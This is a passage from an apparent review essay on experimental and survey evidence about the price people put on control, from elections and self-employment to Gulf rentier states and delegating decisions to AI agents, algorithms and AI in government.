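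The experiments therefore don't imply that people would prefer to be rich but powerless just because AI could raise their incomes by more than 200%. When the societies in the 2023 simulation were equally rich, about three quarters of people preferred the one with elections. People who wanted to rule without elections would have to persuade the public that elections put prosperity at risk, for instance because voters would slow down the technology or share out its proceeds badly. If the public believed them, people would again be choosing between elections and higher income, and the prices estimated in the experiments would apply.

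The same is true if a government or company offers people wealth in exchange for giving up elections, and their only alternative is to stay as poor as before. Many people might then accept, particularly those on low incomes.

### Safety may buy more than money

Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) ran conjoint experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. In *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, they report that people in all six countries cared most about living in a safe country with free and fair elections. Many would give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to become wealthy.

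That seems to conflict with the modest price that Adserà and colleagues found in India. The two results may be compatible, because whether people turn down wealth depends on how much they are offered. Also, Chu and colleagues described individual wealth rather than monthly income, and people may find it easier to imagine what they would do with an income.

Both teams found that people place a high value on safety. In the 2025 experiment, people would have wanted roughly one extra average income to accept a society where they were frequently, rather than rarely, afraid to walk alone at night. The other team found that in Singapore, 50 more days without fear out of every 100 raised the chance that respondents would choose a society by 49 percentage points, while elections raised it by 15. The figures for China were 30 and 9. Elections clearly mattered more than safety only in Argentina. A government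 that wanted to abolish elections might therefore win more support by promising protection than by promising money, at least where people already felt threatened.

### The price of democracy's other parts

A society can keep its elections while losing other limits on those in power. In 2024 political scientists estimated how much income people would want in exchange for giving up each of several limits, using a conjoint experiment with about 13,000 people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Respondents compared countries that differed in whether elections were free and fair, whether the government censored critical media, whether it let the opposition demonstrate, and whether it obeyed the courts, answered to parliament and kept to the law.

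In every country, people wanted more income to give up free elections than to give up any other principle, but the amount varied from 60% of the average income in Portugal and 71% in Britain to 197% in Sweden. They wanted much less for the other principles. In most of the countries, they would have given up the freedom to demonstrate for about 30% more income. Israelis wanted 90% for elections but only 13% for parliamentary oversight of the government.

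In all seven countries, however, the five other principles together were worth more to people than elections. The researchers estimated that a majority in Sweden would give up all five only if their incomes rose by about 500%. A government that removed these protections one at a time might therefore meet less resistance than one that removed them all at once.

These prices share the main weakness of the 2023 study, because the researchers used its income levels and so also had to extrapolate. They also warn that the absolute prices depend on which other features a conjoint experiment includes. The ranking of the principles is more reliable, since all of them appeared in the same experiment. But people may have valued elections partly because they assumed that free elections require a free press and a free opposition. If so, the estimated price of elections includes some of the value people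 place on the other principles.

### What people would take for a single vote

The choices in conjoint experiments are hypothetical. In *The Value of the Right to Vote*, Tontrup and Morton (2015) offered participants real money to give up their voting rights during an actual election. Significantly more participants refused than went on to vote, so some people turned down money to keep a right they then didn't use.

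Participants were also more willing to take money for abstaining than for giving up the right to vote. Either way they would cast no vote, so the difference can't come from any effect on the result. Tontrup and Morton concluded that people value their status as voters, whether or not they vote. This is some of the most direct evidence that people value political control for its own sake. Still, some participants may have refused to sell the right because they thought doing so was shameful, and others may have wanted to keep the option of voting if they changed their minds.

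In a second experiment, Tontrup and Morton paid people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. These people then learned more about the parties' positions, although the payment didn't depend on it. Low turnout is therefore weak evidence that people would happily give up the right to vote.

Surveys about selling votes seem to suggest the opposite. Just before the 2016 elections, political scientists asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans whether they would accept money from a campaign worker to vote for a particular candidate for Congress. They started at $25 and raised the offer each time a respondent refused. 12% accepted $25, 20% accepted $100 or less and 32% accepted $1,000 or less. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2018 with 1,206 people from a website for paid tasks, 42% accepted $1,000 or less. Even among those who rated the importance of living in a democracy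 10 out of 10, 32% said they would sell their vote for that amount.

These offers were imaginary, so the answers could be wrong in either direction. Some people may have been embarrassed to admit that they would sell, while others may have agreed to a sale they would never make if their friends could find out. A majority said they would refuse $1,000 for a single vote in a congressional race. Suppose a voter thinks her candidate's victory is worth $100,000 to her, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Her vote is then worth one cent to her as a way to influence the result. People who refuse $1,000 must have some other reason, such as a sense of duty, respect for the law or the value they place on being a voter.

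A person can consistently ask for very little to sell one vote and a great deal to give up elections. In the surveys, 42% of people would sell a vote for $1,000 or less, while the average American in the 2025 experiment wanted 125% of the average income to give up elections, which is $90,000 a year if the average income is $6,000 a month. Someone who sells one vote can vote again next time, and everyone else's votes still hold the government to account, but she loses both if elections are abolished.

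The gap between the price of one vote and the value people place on elections creates a problem when many people sell. Each sale does almost no harm to the seller but slightly weakens the protection that elections give everybody. In a country of 10 million voters who would each sell for $1,000, someone could buy every vote for $10 billion. Compensating those voters for the loss of elections, at $90,000 each per year, would cost $900 billion a year. The buyer could therefore gain complete control for a small fraction of what elections were worth to the voters, and every voter could end up worse off despite having sold freely.

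Buying votes is difficult today because it is illegal and the secret ballot stops buyers from checking how people voted. A government could get around both obstacles by offering a larger income to anyone who permanently gave up the right to vote. Many people might accept even if they would reject a proposal to abolish elections, because each would expect the others to keep voting. Some might refuse, since participants in Tontrup and Morton's study were more reluctant to give up the right to vote than to stay home on election day.

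## Do people give up real money or comfort for control outside the laboratory?

Participants in the delegation experiments gave up cents to keep control of a decision, and the result had no lasting effect on them. Choosing a career or an electricity contract can affect a person's income and comfort for years. But control outside the laboratory usually comes with other advantages and drawbacks, so it is harder to tell whether people are giving up money or comfort for control itself.

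### Working for oneself

Many people who run their own business would earn more working for somebody else. In *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (2000), Hamilton found that most people who became self-employed earned less at first than they could have as employees, and that their earnings then grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35%. Hamilton found that less able employees moving into self-employment did not explain the gap, and concluded that self-employment has substantial benefits besides money.

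If the whole earnings gap were the price of independence, that price would be far larger than the premium found in the laboratory. When self-employment pays £65 and a job pays £100, the job pays 54% more. By the same measure, the principals in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's experiment wanted 16.7% more before they would give up control.

Part of the gap may not be real, because self-employed people can hide income from the tax authorities and may hide it from survey interviewers too. Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley estimated in 2014 that self-employed Americans understate their incomes in surveys by about 25%. At that rate, someone who reports £65 would earn about £87, which would cut a 35% gap to 13%. Hamilton allowed for underreporting and still found that the typical business owner earned less.

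Optimism could lead business owners to accept low earnings even if they don't value independence. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 new American business owners about their prospects in 1988, 81% put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Owners who expect their business to make them rich later aren't knowingly giving up money for independence.

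Starting a business can also make financial sense even when it will probably fail, because the owner can go back to a job. *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Dillon and Stanton, 2017) found that people often move between jobs and self-employment, in a pattern that suggests they try self-employment to learn what they can earn. Suppose a job pays £35,000 a year, and a new business has a one in four chance of earning its owner £60,000 a year and otherwise earns £20,000. The average income in the first year is only £30,000. But if the owners of the weak businesses then return to their jobs, the average from the second year on is £41,250. Trying is financially worthwhile for anyone who plans to work for more than a couple of years, even if they don't want to be their own boss.

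This option value better explains why people start businesses than why they keep them. After ten years, owners should know roughly what they can earn, and those who care only about money should have left if a job would pay more. Some may have stayed because employers would no longer pay them what they earned in their old jobs.

Self-employed people also differ widely. According to *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, people who set up a company tend to have been well paid as employees, and the most able and rule-breaking among them gain the most from switching. People who work for themselves without forming a company tended to have low pay before, and some of them may have had few good jobs to choose from.

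Job satisfaction also suggests a taste for independence. In *The Value of Autonomy*, Benz and Frey found that self-employed people in 23 countries were substantially more satisfied with their work than employees, and attributed the difference to greater autonomy. Their *Being Independent is a Great Thing* (2008) reports that self-employed people were more satisfied whatever their income or hours. This makes it less likely that owners are merely trapped or mistaken about their prospects. But people who like independence are more likely to become self-employed, and those who dislike it can leave, so the results don't show that an average employee would be happier running a business. Findings on self-employed people's life satisfaction have also been much less consistent.

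Self-employment mainly gives people personal control, though owners with staff also have power over others. The earnings gap is good evidence that some people will accept a lower income for years to work for themselves. We don't know how much income they give up for control itself.

### What employees would pay for autonomy

In a study published in 2017, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais gave applicants for real work at an American call centre a choice between two jobs. One was a standard office job and the other differed from it in one feature. The researchers varied the pay of each at random.

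On average, applicants would have given up 20% of their wages to avoid a job in which the employer set their schedule at short notice, and 8% for the option of working from home. Most would have given up nothing to set their own hours, although a minority valued this highly.

Mas and Pallais traced most of the 20% to the evening and weekend work that such a schedule could bring. Applicants were therefore paying largely for better hours, which is an instrumental reason to want control, rather than out of interference aversion.

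Nicole Maestas and colleagues offered similar choices to a broader sample of Americans, though the jobs were hypothetical. On average, respondents valued setting their own schedule at about 9% of pay, choosing how to do their work at only a few percent, and ten days of paid leave at about 16%. Choosing how to do the work is the closest of these to the decision rights studied in the laboratory, so the typical employee seems to value independence much less than the earnings gap for business owners would suggest.

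Some people care much more about control than average. The economist Thomas Lindh, in a 2004 *Comment on Matthias Benz and Bruno S. Frey*, wrote that his satisfaction as a researcher came more from choosing his questions than from his income, which he could have earned more easily elsewhere. People like him can choose independent jobs, while others take the better-paid ones. Neither job study shows what people would want in return for losing every choice about their work, because the alternatives in both studies changed only a few features of an ordinary job.

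### Letting the power company turn down the heating

Some electricity companies pay households for permission to switch off their appliances when power is short, but few customers join. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, cites a review of 32 such programmes in which an average of 9.4% of customers took part. Those who stay out might value control, distrust the company, or need their air conditioning most on the days when the company would turn it off.

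Korting built a laboratory version with 180 Cornell University students to isolate control. They earned $1 for each word they found in a grid of letters, and they could pay for 60 seconds instead of 30. On average, they said the extra time was worth $2.66. Korting then offered a lottery with an 80% chance that they could buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance that they couldn't buy it at all, just as a household may lose its air conditioning on a few hot days. Students stated the highest fixed price they would prefer to this lottery.

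A student with average tastes who cared only about average earnings would accept a price of up to

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53.

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would raise that figure somewhat. Even after Korting allowed for this, students would pay 29 cents more than predicted, a premium of 17.2%. When the stakes doubled, the premium rose to 59 cents. Some of the premium was probably error, because students also stated prices about 8% too high for a lottery in which they could always buy the time at a price they were willing to pay. Subtracting that 8% from the 17.2% leaves a premium of about 9%.

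A random draw took away the choice in this experiment, so students weren't trying to avoid another person's decision. They may simply have liked having an option. Korting also excluded 137 people, mostly because they seemed confused or inattentive, so the figures describe careful students rather than households.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, randomly invited some Canadian households to a programme in which the electricity company would turn down their heating, water heater or car charger for three hours at a time, about three times a month. They invited others to a programme with the same equipment, in which households had to turn the appliances down themselves using a phone app. Both programmes paid households C$1 to C$6 each time they cut their use enough.

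Of the invited households, 42% joined the company-run programme and 48% joined the one they ran themselves. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it was real, about one in eight of the households that would have accepted the equipment under their own control turned it down when the company was in charge. Households in the company-run programme could override the company's control by pressing a button, but they did so for only 4% of the appliances.

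Households that kept control earned less money in rewards because they cut their electricity use by only 4.8% on average when asked, compared with 26.3% in the company-run programme. Many apparently found the decision too much trouble, since on days when they didn't open the app they cut their use by only about 2%. They don't seem to have given up the money for the pleasure of deciding.

The households had already downloaded the company's app, so they probably trusted it more than most customers do. Each household also saw only one offer, and the company-run programme required less effort, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have disliked it. Most importantly, the households kept the final say because they had an override button. Liepold and Madlener report in *What Will You Accept?* (2025) that money mattered most to 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who compared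 similar contracts, but they would accept less if they kept some means of control. *One service fits all* notes that owners of electric cars tend to insist on controlling when they charge, while other people prefer automation, though a driver who might need the car at night has a practical reason to insist.

Households that readily accept $3 to give up personal control over a few hours of heating or charging might react differently if a company decided when they could leave home.

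### The Gulf monarchies

Citizens of the oil-rich Gulf states are the closest existing example of people who are materially comfortable but have little political control. Their governments have long provided state jobs, cheap fuel and generous benefits while taxing them very little. Elected bodies have no effective power outside Kuwait and, to a lesser extent, Bahrain. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they depend on income from natural resources, and many have argued that their governments use this income to keep citizens politically quiet.

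Gengler (2016), in *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, tested the argument with surveys of citizens in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. Respondents in Kuwait, Oman and Qatar said how far they agreed that citizens should always support the state's decisions, even ones they disagree with. In Bahrain, Gengler had to use a question about trust in government institutions instead. People who were more satisfied with their finances were more deferential or trusting in every country except Oman.

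The link depended on what else people wanted from their government. Gengler asked respondents to pick the two most important of several national goals, including economic development, security and stability, and giving people more say. The table shows the estimated share of Qataris who would strongly agree that citizens should always support the state.

| Satisfaction with own finances | Stability is top priority | Stability is not a priority |
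|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 64% | 18% |
| Low | 68% | 38% |
| Average | 70% | 50% |

Among Qataris who didn't make stability a priority, the share rose to 62% for those highly satisfied with their finances. Among the roughly two thirds of citizens who put stability first, financial satisfaction made no significant difference. Gengler concludes that Gulf rulers can win support more cheaply by offering protection than benefits, which gives them a reason to exaggerate threats. Respondents in several conjoint experiments also valued safety highly.

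Satisfaction and deference could go together for other reasons, since people who like their government may judge their own finances more favorably. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (2024) avoids this problem with an experiment on 9,721 people in Algeria, another state that depends on oil and gas. During mass protests against the regime, the researchers told some respondents about the country's high fuel subsidies and low taxes. Those respondents rated the government's performance more highly but were no less likely to say they would join protests or to demand representation. Algerians are much poorer than Qataris, and the experiment only told them about benefits they already had. Still, it suggests that people can approve of what a government provides and also want a say in how it is run.

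Generous benefits have not always prevented unrest in the Gulf either. In early 2011, Kuwait's government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, over $3,500, and free basic foods for more than a year. That November, protesters stormed the parliament building and demanded that the prime minister resign. *Ethnic Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (Gengler, 2011) reports that hundreds of thousands of people joined an uprising in Bahrain in February 2011. Troops from neighbouring states helped crush it a month later. Moritz, in *Reformers and the Rentier State*, interviewed 135 citizens of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman and found that even some people whose benefits should have kept them loyal challenged the state.

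These protests don't prove that well-treated citizens wanted power for its own sake. Many of Bahrain's protesters belonged to its Shia Muslim majority, which the Sunni ruling family had long excluded from power, and they objected to unequal treatment. How governments share out benefits seems to matter even in Qatar, the richest state. *What Money Can't Buy*, which uses a national survey, found that Qataris who thought the distribution was unfair were less satisfied with what the state gave them, however well off they were. Like responders in the ultimatum game, they cared about fairness as well as the amount they received.

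A lack of protest doesn't prove that people accept the arrangement either. Gulf governments increasingly treat even peaceful opposition as a threat to national security, so people who object have good reason to stay silent and may also hide their views in surveys. Only a few years after the uprising, nearly three quarters of Bahraini respondents reported high or very high trust in government institutions. The protesters may have been a minority or changed their minds, but fear is at least as plausible an explanation. Shockley and Gengler's *Sharing citizenship* found that even on the less dangerous subject of who should be allowed to become a citizen, Qataris' direct answers conflicted with their choices in experiments.

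The surveys also leave out most residents of some of these countries. Nearly nine in ten people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many of whom moved there to earn several times what they could at home. They accepted having no political control in return for money, which is closer to a real exchange than anything the citizens faced. But most foreign workers were escaping low wages rather than choosing between two comfortable lives, and they could expect to go home eventually. Many also gave up personal control, because their right to stay depended on their employer.

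Citizens are a better comparison for a world of shared wealth, but still a limited one. They are a privileged minority in their own country, they can see wars and collapsed states nearby, and most have never had a government they could vote out. Nobody can observe how the same people would behave if they were equally rich and safe but free to object.

### Does freedom or wealth make people happier?

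In cross-national studies, freedom seems to predict well-being better than wealth does. In 2011 Ronald Fischer and Diana Boer combined data on more than 400,000 people in 63 countries and found that a country's individualism predicted anxiety, burnout and other signs of poor mental health better than its wealth did. Wealth seemed to help mainly because richer countries were more individualist. Paolo Verme, using surveys from more than 80 countries, reported in 2009 that people's ratings of their "freedom of choice and control" over their lives predicted their life satisfaction better than their income or health did.

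Neither study measured decision rights. Individualism is a feature of a country's culture, and Verme's question is about how much personal control people feel they have. A cheerful person may give a high answer to both that question and the one about life satisfaction, even if she has no more control than her neighbours. Being satisfied, healthy and successful can also make people feel in control, rather than the other way round.

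Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of freedom and wealth on happiness. If a pay rise makes a woman happier because she can now afford to leave a bad boss, a study that compares people who feel equally free will count that benefit as an effect of freedom rather than money. Income is also hard to measure accurately, and because richer people tend to feel freer, some of its effect will show up as an effect of freedom. Better statistics can reduce these errors, but only an outside change in people's freedom or income could show which one made them happier.

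The Gulf states complicate the claim that people need political control to be happy. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, the United Arab Emirates ranked slightly above Britain and the United States in how people rated their own lives. Many of those people choose their own homes, holidays and careers, so they may have much of the personal control that Verme's question covers. Their ratings can't show whether they would be happier with a vote, or whether they would give up any income to get one.

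## Do people guard control against machines as they do against people?

In the Gulf monarchies and in most of the experiments on control, when people don't make a decision themselves, another person makes it. With AI, a machine could make it instead, and people might mind that either less or more.

People might mind losing control to a machine less than losing it to another person, because a machine has no wish to dominate anyone. Interference aversion should matter less, just as Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay less to keep a coin toss from deciding for them than to keep a stranger from deciding. Giving way to a machine also need not feel like losing status to a rival.

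People might mind losing control to a machine more than to a person because a machine may be harder to argue with. A citizen can explain her unusual circumstances to an official, appeal to his sympathy or shame him in the newspapers. Being heard by a program may also mean less to people who don't believe it can respect them.

But unlike a coin, an AI system works towards goals, which a company or government usually sets. People who see the system as a tool of its owners have the same reasons to resist it as to resist the owners.

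The earlier experiments with computer opponents, on delegation and unfair offers, found no consistent difference in how people responded to machines and to other people, so they don't settle the question.

People may also keep a decision from a machine just because they expect it to decide badly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed a human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Such distrust is an instrumental reason to keep control.

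### Taking advice and handing over

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a negotiation people would leave to AI. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where each colour was worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Google language model:

- The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
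- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI's help. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the Advisor if they played again, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI. The Advisor was the most popular choice even though players spent about ten seconds of each 60-second turn waiting for the model, which left them less time to think about its advice.

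This preference may reduce groups' gains, but the evidence is weak. Groups did best with the Delegate, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the maximum possible gains than groups in an earlier experiment that had no AI. But Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help with those earlier groups, and after they corrected for making three comparisons, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

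Players could also have kept control and given up very little. When they used the Advisor for an offer and the others accepted it, the trade produced an average combined gain of 3.20 for the two traders, compared with 3.29 for the Delegate's trades. Trades that players in the Advisor games proposed without help produced only 2.68. So players lost more by ignoring good advice than by keeping the final say.

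Many players had no reason to think the advice was good, because Zhu and colleagues didn't tell them that the model traded better than most people. They didn't want to push anyone towards delegating. One player who wanted no help wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". Another liked the Advisor partly because "I still have full control", which sounds more like valuing control for its own sake. A third player chose the Delegate because they preferred "that someone else make the decision". Similarly, about a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants paid to avoid choosing.

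Players also used the Delegate and the Advisor at more similar rates than their stated preferences would suggest. In games where the Delegate was the only help available, 65% of players let it make at least one offer, compared with 72% who used the Advisor for at least one. Players could take back control on the next turn, which probably made them more willing to hand it over.

### The right to overrule the algorithm

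Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, did more to convince people that the machine was competent. Their 300 participants, in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, ran firms that competed in pairs. In each round, both firms set a price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were the same, but would not pay more than 4. Two firms that both charged 4 earned 120 points each. If one cut its price to 3, it took every customer and earned 180, until its rival retaliated.

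A hundred participants set prices themselves. Another hundred could hand their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each of five games, but couldn't overrule it until the game ended. The last hundred could use the same algorithm and overrule it in any round. The algorithm had learned to charge 4, punish a rival's price cut by dropping to 1, and return to 4 if the rival cooperated. Participants saw how much it had earned in a previous experiment and practised against it for 15 rounds.

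On average, 53% of participants adopted the algorithm when they had to hand over control completely, and 82% did when they could overrule it. Adoption fell with experience in both groups, by about 5 percentage points per game without the right to overrule and about 2 points with it.

The 29-point gap overstates how much people value control for its own sake. Someone who can overrule the algorithm gets a free recommendation and can still undercut her rival, so a person who cared only about money might also accept advice but refuse to hand over the decision. Participants also never chose between the two arrangements, because the researchers assigned them to one or the other.

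The right to overrule did not make participants richer. They often used it to undercut each other, and customers paid an average of 2.21, compared with 2.95 when adoption meant handing over pricing completely. Since the firms had no costs, lower prices meant each pair earned less in total.

Neither experiment had a version with a human adviser or delegate, so people might insist just as firmly on the final say over a human negotiator or pricing manager. Owens and colleagues' participants were reluctant to bet on another person's puzzle-solving even when they thought that person was more likely to succeed.

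### Travel bookings and therapy

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for their users. The researchers described 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each respondent considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want AI to do if it could do all of it.

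Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Most answers fell in between, but they differed a lot by area. For communication, such as scheduling appointments, respondents wanted complete automation in 25% of cases. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted it in only 10% of cases and wanted no AI at all in 32%.

Trust explained these answers better than anything else Wheeler and colleagues measured. On a five-point scale, each extra point of trust in the agent went with about half a point more automation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with a drop of less than a tenth of a point. Privacy concerns and the task's effect on a person's identity made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other answers.

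Wheeler and colleagues' survey suggests that people mostly keep tasks from AI because they doubt it will do them well. But it didn't ask respondents to suppose that the agent would do a task as well as they would, so the answers can't separate a taste for control from doubts about competence. A person may also distrust a competent agent because she suspects it serves the company that made it.

Respondents who wanted some automation also described how the AI should work. In about half of the usable answers, they asked it to carry out the task, and in two thirds they asked it to help or work alongside them. Many asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did. One of these respondents wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. The true share who want a final say is probably higher, because people may not mention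 something they take for granted.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked about human workers, so their survey comes closer than the two experiments to comparing people with machines. Respondents trusted a human worker more than an AI agent (3.41 versus 3.02 out of 5), and trusted a human and an AI working together about as much as the human alone. But the respondents already used AI, and 62% of them had a positive view of it, so the general public might hand over less to AI.

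### Who should divide the money?

People who cannot make a decision themselves may still care who makes it for them. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let participants choose only between a human and an algorithm as the decision-maker. The 212 people in their online experiment, nearly all of them students recruited in Hamburg, first earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. They were then paired, and a third party could redistribute the tokens within each pair.

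The human decision-maker was another participant, who was paid a flat €10 and told to be fair. The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people who had earlier said what they considered a fair division. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens in the counting task and the other none, 76% of them had left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%. Each participant said which decision-maker they wanted, and if the two people in a pair disagreed, the computer followed one of them at random.

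Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time, as interference aversion would predict.

Chugunova and Luhan tested another explanation, that people choose algorithms to avoid favouritism. At the start, everyone picked their preferred painting from a pair. In one version of the experiment, the human decision-maker knew which painting each participant had picked, and the participants knew the decision-maker's pick. Psychologists have found that even such a trivial difference can lead people to favour their own group. But participants chose the algorithm 64% of the time in this version, whether or not they shared the decision-maker's taste. A shared taste in paintings may have been too weak a reason to expect favouritism.

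The result could also reflect a preference for collective judgement. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on several hundred people's views of fairness, while the alternative was one stranger who might have odd ideas. Those who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which counts somewhat against this explanation. To settle the question, researchers would need to offer a panel of several hundred people as a third option.

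Afterwards, participants were slightly happier with the human decisions than with the algorithm's and rated them as slightly fairer, even when Chugunova and Luhan controlled for how the tokens were divided and for the algorithm's less consistent choices. So people preferred beforehand to have the machine decide, but then liked its decisions a little less than a human's. If that pattern holds for larger matters, a population could agree to let machines decide and be less content with the arrangement than it had expected.

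### Working for an algorithm

The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested how people react when an algorithm makes a decision about them that they didn't ask for. They ran the experiment in 2023 with more than 1,500 American workers on an online job site and published it in 2026. King's College London summarises it in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*.

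The workers applied for a task that paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Some got it, and the rest got a task that paid $1. A message told them that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the decision. The researchers had actually assigned the jobs at random, and everyone did the same work. Any difference between workers who were told a person had decided and those who were told an algorithm had must therefore come from that belief.

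Workers who believed an algorithm had made their assignment were less satisfied with it and put less effort into the work. This favours the view that people mind a machine deciding for them more than a person doing so. It fits less well with the idea that they object only to being subject to another person's will, since the algorithm should then have bothered them less.

However, doubts about the algorithm's judgement could explain much of this. Some workers complained that a program couldn't know how they would perform, though others made much the same complaint about the staff member, writing that Danielle or Daniel had no idea what they could do. All the workers could comment on the decision, so the algorithm was not obviously harder to argue with.

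When Margalit and Raviv surveyed the workers again several days later, those who had worked for the algorithm were no more or less willing to see algorithms make government decisions, such as whom to release on parole. It made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid job. Part of the work was to read experts' comments, and people who had read favourable comments about AI did become more willing to let governments use it. People may resent being managed by a machine without that resentment changing their political opinions, at least after a single short job.

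### Better decisions and less control

Public anger about algorithms in government has often followed serious errors. In the Netherlands, an algorithm used to detect fraud in child benefits wrongly flagged thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. We can't tell from such cases whether people would object to a system that worked.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied that question with 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read about three government tasks: handling taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. In some descriptions, officials did the work, as they do now. In others, AI did routine parts of it, with clear advantages. A third set described the same advantages but added one of three warnings.

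Respondents then said how much they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces beyond their control were making decisions about their lives. The table gives the average, where 7 is the strongest feeling of lost control.

| Description of the task | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work, with benefits | 4.50 |
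| The same, but government comes to depend on AI and loses its human expertise | 5.43 |
| The same, but people may be unable to challenge AI decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, but people can't see how the AI decides | 5.43 |

When respondents read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so the rise suggests that many people believed the AI would do the job well. Yet respondents also felt less in control, which distrust of the AI's competence can't easily explain. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people mind giving up control to AI for reasons other than the quality of its decisions.

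The effect of AI with benefits alone was small, though, and part of it may come from the wording. The official version described the current arrangement, while the AI version described a change, and people may be more likely to say they are "losing" control when something changes. A reform that moved the work to a different group of officials might have had a similar effect.

All three warnings had much larger effects. The share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45% when officials did the work to 82% when the description warned of dependence on AI. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. So people care about as much whether they can understand a machine's decision, and whether the government could ever go back to working without AI, as whether they can challenge the decision.

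These problems aren't unique to machines. Governments have employed officials who gave no reasons and heard no appeals. Wuttke and colleagues didn't describe such officials to respondents, who might have felt just as powerless in front of them. The experiment does show that an AI's good performance would not by itself make people feel they still had a say, and that the AI's owners could reduce the resentment by letting people appeal to someone.

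### A machine instead of an opponent

How people feel about a machine making a decision also depends on who would decide instead. *Ad Machina* surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had first appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the survey could truthfully present him as either party's choice.

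People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. The researchers estimated that support for AI rose by over 45% among those whose view of him changed as a result. The AI was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how people felt about Powell. Freundt and Herz found that the decision-maker's identity had a similar effect.

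Party loyalty therefore affected people's choices, although a taste in paintings had not, probably because people expect political opponents to make decisions that hurt them. That is an instrumental reason to prefer the machine. Respondents also could not have set the interest rate or voted on it themselves, so those who chose AI gave up none of their own control. They were choosing between two distant authorities, as a divided public might do if each side would rather have a machine in power than the other party.

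### What polls add

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll of 1,496 people from the autumn of 2025. Among likely American voters aged 18 to 39, 41% would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over the majority of public policy, while 49% would oppose it. Smaller shares would let AI determine individual rights (36%) or control the world's largest militaries (35%).

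The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and called the results a sign of an "incredibly dangerous trajectory". A sponsor that wants to sound an alarm has reason to prefer questions that produce striking answers. The question about militaries mentioned the aim of reducing deaths in war but not what could go wrong. However, the main question was explicit about taking power away from lawmakers, which should have put some people off, and 21% still strongly supported the idea.

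The proposal would take power from politicians rather than directly from the respondents. Respondents could support it while assuming that they would still vote and that voters could switch the system off. That helps reconcile the poll with the high value Americans put on elections in the conjoint experiments. The Heartland Institute's own explanation is that young people think their institutions are too broken for AI to make things worse.

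Whether people say they would accept rule by AI can depend heavily on the alternative they are offered. *Who Russians Really Want in Charge*, published by the Center for the National Interest, reports a poll in which 55% of economically active Russians said they would rather be governed by an AI algorithm than by their current corrupt officials. Paul Saunders, who wrote the commentary, interprets this as a protest vote. Even people who dislike the idea of machine rule might choose it over "corrupt officials".

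Americans sound more protective of their say when a company would otherwise decide. In a spring 2026 survey, Fathom's *AI Governance* found that 53% preferred shared decision-making about AI and 35% preferred leaving it to companies. But only 43% rated community input in AI decisions as "very important", compared with 90% for child safety. More respondents also trusted independent experts to govern AI (71%) than trusted elected officials to do so (37%). Many people apparently want somebody competent to keep AI companies in check more than they want to take part themselves.

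Fathom tried to make its questions harder by including costs, and 87% of respondents considered it important to hold someone accountable for harm from AI even if this created liability risks for companies. But those costs fall on companies, and respondents didn't have to imagine giving up any of their own income. Fathom also argues for giving independent experts a larger role in overseeing AI, so its results support its own position, as the Heartland Institute's do.

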